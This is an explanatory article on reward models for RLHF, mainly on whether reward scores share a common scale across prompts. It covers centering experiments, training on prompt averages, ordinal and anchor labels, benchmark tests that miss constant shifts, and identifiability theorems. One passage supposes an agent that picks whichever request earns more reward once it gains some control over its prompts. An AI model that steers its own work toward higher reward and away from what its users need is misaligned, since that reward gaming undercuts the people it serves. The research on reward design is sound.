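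The loss appeared whether the researchers kept 10 percent of the answers or 70 percent. It also appeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 did the scoring, with drops of 0.10 and 0.22 points. On prompts with instructions that a program can check, the share of kept answers that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points with centering. The evidence was weaker on news summaries, where only four of the six models had a clear loss. The size of the loss also depends on which models write the reference answers, not only on the prompts.

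Centering selected fewer answers from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers and more from the third with the worst-rated. The lower ratings are a disadvantage for someone compiling examples of good answers, but the shift may be useful for training a model, because a model learns little about hard prompts from a collection drawn mostly from easy ones.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test of this. They selected training data with and without centering and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set. The two sets shared fewer than half their examples, but two judge models found no difference between the trained models. However, neither trained model clearly beat the untrained one, and the judges usually changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. There is evidence that a common scale improves selection,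 but not yet that it improves the model trained on the selected data.

### Training on prompt averages

Ratings can teach a reward model each prompt's average directly. Let e be an answer's score minus its rating. For the answers to one prompt,

average of e² = variance of e + (average of e)².

Ordinary training on squared error includes both terms. The first depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the variance unchanged. The second penalizes any gap between the prompt's average score and its average rating.

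Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared three versions of their model that differed only in the second term. One learned from the correct averages, another learned from averages shuffled among the prompts, and the third had no second term. They trained each version on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, five times at each of two model sizes, and tested it on 1,123 others.

| Target for each prompt's average | Rating of kept answers, 1.7B model | Pairs ranked correctly, 1.7B model | Rating of kept answers, 0.6B model | Pairs ranked correctly, 0.6B model |
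|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled average | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At the larger size, using the correct averages as targets raised the rating of the kept answers by about 0.12 points compared with using no target. That is roughly a quarter of the model's total advantage over random selection, and the improvement appeared in all five runs. Shuffled averages did not produce this improvement at either size, so it came from correct information about each prompt, not just from having a target.

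The version without averages ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better but selected worse answers overall. It would therefore have scored higher on benchmarks that test only such rankings, despite being the worse model for this job.

A second experiment trained models on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later data set, and included a Bradley–Terry model. With the correct averages as targets, the kept answers had a rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the Bradley–Terry model. The version with no target for the averages, which is just as shift-invariant as Bradley–Terry, scored 3.16. So about two-thirds of the gap must come from something other than shift invariance, such as learning from the sizes of rating differences or using different training settings.

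It is unclear how much there is to learn about prompt averages. In HelpSteer, about 26 percent of the variation in ratings lies between prompts, while in HelpSteer2 the share is close to zero. The two datasets differ in who rated the answers, which models wrote them and how the rating worked, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't separate these causes. One possible cause is the contrast effect described earlier, because HelpSteer2's raters scored answers one after another. This effect could hide that both answers to a prompt are good or both bad. Ratings of the two answers to a HelpSteer2 prompt are in fact slightly negatively correlated.

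### How comparisons can teach the level

The three models that learned only from comparisons lost at least as much from centering as the three that learned from ratings. The comparison-only models' average scores for each prompt must therefore have contained useful information, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on those averages.

A more direct measure supports the same conclusion. Across HelpSteer prompts, the reward models' average scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of that correlation arises because both averages cover the same four answers per prompt. When the researchers averaged the scores of two answers and the ratings of the other two, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of two answers predicted ratings of the other two only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.38.

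A likely explanation is that one network scores every answer to every prompt. Suppose it learns to subtract 2 points for a factual error from pairs in which only one answer has an error. It then subtracts 2 points wherever it finds one. If all four answers to a hard question contain errors, all four lose 2 points and the prompt's average falls, even though comparing those four could not have revealed the shared flaw. Adding the 2 points back to every answer for that prompt would not change the loss, but nothing in training pushes the network to do so.

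The experiments are consistent with a network that has learned to penalize irrelevance in general. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction reduced the correlation between average scores and average ratings to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful information depends on how well an answer fits its prompt. Pairing answers with the wrong prompts lowered their scores by 1.2 to 4.0 standard deviations. The language model that a reward model starts from may also supply some sense of what a good answer is. Exposure to the test data is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Tulu 3 lost 0.15 points from centering and its documentation reports no training on either HelpSteer set.

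Reward model scores also vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. In HelpSteer2, 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six models' scores lies between prompts, although almost none of the variation in human ratings does. Most of the models also gave lower scores to answers to longer prompts, but people did not rate those answers clearly lower. This noise is hard to separate from the useful information in the scores. In a test on new prompts, giving different weights to a prompt's average score and an answer's distance from that average did not clearly improve on the original scores.

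This matters for a company that accepts only answers above a minimum score. The researchers set each model's threshold to accept 30 percent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The thresholds accepted 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but five of the six accepted 46 to 60 percent in HelpSteer2. The higher rates may be appropriate, since an absolute standard should accept more answers when the answers are better, and the average rating of the accepted answers stayed fairly steady, changing by at most 0.13. But those five thresholds became worse at keeping out bad answers, as the share of accepted answers rated below 2 rose from under 3 percent to between 3 and 9 percent. Differences between the two groups of raters may account for some of these changes.

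The scale of reward scores can also differ between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on human preferences and compared the scores with the answers' ranks. The relation varied from prompt to prompt, so a one-point increase in score may move an answer from the middle of the ranking to the top on one prompt and hardly change its rank on another. Replacing scores with ranks would remove these differences, but the best of 100 poor answers would then rank as high as the best of 100 excellent ones.

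### Labels that fix the level

Several projects from 2026 train reward models on labels that apply to a single answer and have the same meaning for every prompt. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from users' next messages in real chatbot conversations. A language model sorted these messages by how satisfied the user was, from rejecting the answer to being explicitly pleased with it. In a sample, 82 percent of messages expressed no opinion and only 1 percent were positive, so the researchers also counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. Dropping the neutral cases left 186,000 answers labeled on a four-level scale.

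In ordinal regression, the model learns to predict the probability that an answer's label is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. This method uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally far apart. It also penalizes adding a constant to every score for a prompt, because that would make the predicted labels wrong.

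To test for a common scale, Peng's team took 948 answers from conversations the model had not seen and measured how often an answer that pleased one user scored higher than an answer, usually on a different topic, that displeased another. Their model did significantly better than reward models trained on comparisons. But the test and training labels came from the same source and sorting procedure, so part of the advantage may come from what the model learned about the complaints this group of users tends to make. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the larger version of the model on HelpSteer, where the answers it kept had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other models.

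User satisfaction is also an imperfect standard, because people often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers found and fixed 572 labels that reflected such complaints, a tiny fraction of the data. Without this correction, the smaller version of their model fell from 90 to 29 percent accuracy at preferring correct refusals.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* labels each answer in a preference pair as good, normal or bad. The model assigns a probability to each whole-number score from 1 to 9, and training shifts the probabilities toward 1 to 3 for bad answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 7 to 9 for good ones. When experts chose 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers to various prompts, the model's scores mostly fell in the matching ranges. A version trained without the quality labels also scored most good answers above 5 and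 most bad ones below. That version computes its score from the probabilities a language model gives to the digits 1 to 9, so it probably inherits some association between higher digits and better quality. The test was also easier than most filtering decisions, since it only required separating excellent answers from terrible ones.

In Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, each answer has an average quality r and a spread s, which represents how much people disagree about it. Comparisons alone can't fix either number, because they leave both the zero point of r and the common unit of r and s open. The researchers therefore add two anchor labels, which record whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares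 of people who think it does, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84 percent of people find an answer acceptable and 50 percent find it good, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. If 69 percent find another answer acceptable and 50 percent find it good, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. The answers are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second. One threshold would not be enough to find both r and s, because it gives only one equation.

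With anchors, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one data set chose the better answer in 78 to 82 percent of RewardBench pairs, compared with 73 percent without them. But the anchors came from the scores of other AI models, so part of the gain may reflect information already in those models. One version used a separate reward model, and if that model learned from comparisons, its own arbitrary constants would pass into the anchors. RewardBench also compares only answers to the same prompt, so the result does not show that the anchors produced a common scale across prompts.

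### Tests that miss the level

Some tests that appear to measure absolute quality would not detect a constant added to every score for a prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts, called Ties, that each have many right answers. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

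Suppose a model gives two correct answers, "red" and "green", scores of 3.0 and 2.6, and a wrong answer, "brown", a score of 1.0. The model passes because the gap between red and green (0.4) is smaller than the gap between green and brown (1.6). If the scores were 5, 2 and 1, the order would still be correct, but the model would fail because the gap between red and green would be the larger one. Training on those scores would mostly teach a policy to say "red". Among the highest-ranked models on the benchmark, scores on this test ranged from 67 to 91 percent, and the model with the best overall result scored 81 percent.

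Unlike pairwise accuracy, Ties tests whether the gaps between scores for the same prompt make sense. But adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question about rainbows would not change either part of the Ties result, so a model could get a perfect score and still be useless for filtering answers across prompts.

Calibration, in its usual sense for preferences, is also not evidence that reward scores share a common scale across prompts. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70 percent chance of winning do win 70 percent of the time. These probabilities depend only on gaps between scores within a prompt. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that better-calibrated reward models tend to be more accurate on benchmarks, though the match is not perfect. Peng's team reports an average calibration error of under 3 percent for their model, but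 this was measured on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so it does not show a common scale.

### Rewards that fit the same data but recommend different behavior

In ordinary RLHF, users choose the prompts, and c(x) has no effect on the best policy. But c(x) can matter if the system gains some control over which prompts it receives. In the table, both rewards have the same gaps between answers to each prompt, so they fit the same comparisons equally well and the same answers score highest under both.

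| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good medical answer | 3 | 3 |
| Poor medical answer | 1 | 1 |
| Good poem | 2 | 7 |
| Poor poem | 1 | 6 |

Suppose an agent has time for only one of two requests. Under Reward 1, it would earn more by answering the medical question (3 points, versus 2 for the poem), but under Reward 2, it would earn more by writing the poem (7 points, versus 3 for the medical answer). Under Reward 2, even a poor poem scores higher than a good medical answer. The comparisons give no reason to trust one reward over the other.

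Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of problem in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They ask which rewards would produce exactly the same data, however much is collected. The data are sufficient for a purpose if all of those rewards lead to the same result.

One of their theorems covers people who compare whole episodes of behavior and make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. These comparisons leave two things about the reward undetermined. The first is the reward for any step that cannot occur in the training environment. If a door is locked throughout training, the comparisons can't show what going through it is worth. The second is a harmless change called potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where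 γ is the discount factor for future rewards. Over an episode, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. If every starting state has the same number, all episodes gain or lose the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the change.

The theorem assumes that people also compare episodes with different starting points. In RLHF, each prompt is a starting point, and people normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons also leave the separate constants undetermined.

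Other kinds of data leave more of the reward function undetermined. An expert's demonstrations depend on the average reward of each action, not on the reward of each possible outcome. Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, while waiting always earns 4. One reward function gives 10 for A and 0 for B, and another gives 0 for A and 10 for B. Pressing earns 5 on average under both, so an expert would press either way. If the environment changes so that A happens 90 percent of the time, pressing earns an average of 9 under the first function and 1 under the second, so an expert would press under the first and wait under the second.

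Skalse and colleagues prove that this failure can be arbitrarily bad. If an action's outcome probabilities have changed, then for any value we choose, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The result requires a reward that can depend on the outcome as well as the action. If annotators see both outcomes, comparing an episode that ended in A with one that ended in B would reveal which outcome is better, so comparisons protect against this particular failure.

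These results show what data can guarantee, but they don't predict what a trained network will do. A network generalizes from similar cases, so the reward it learns is not a random one among those that fit its data. This is probably why models trained on comparisons select good answers from HelpSteer as well as they do. But how a network generalizes depends on the network and its training data, so developers have to retest a reward when they use it in a new setting.

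They can also collect a second kind of data. Skalse's team proves that if each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. In the example of the two requests, accurately rating one medical answer and one poem on the same scale would be enough to tell Reward 1 from Reward 2.
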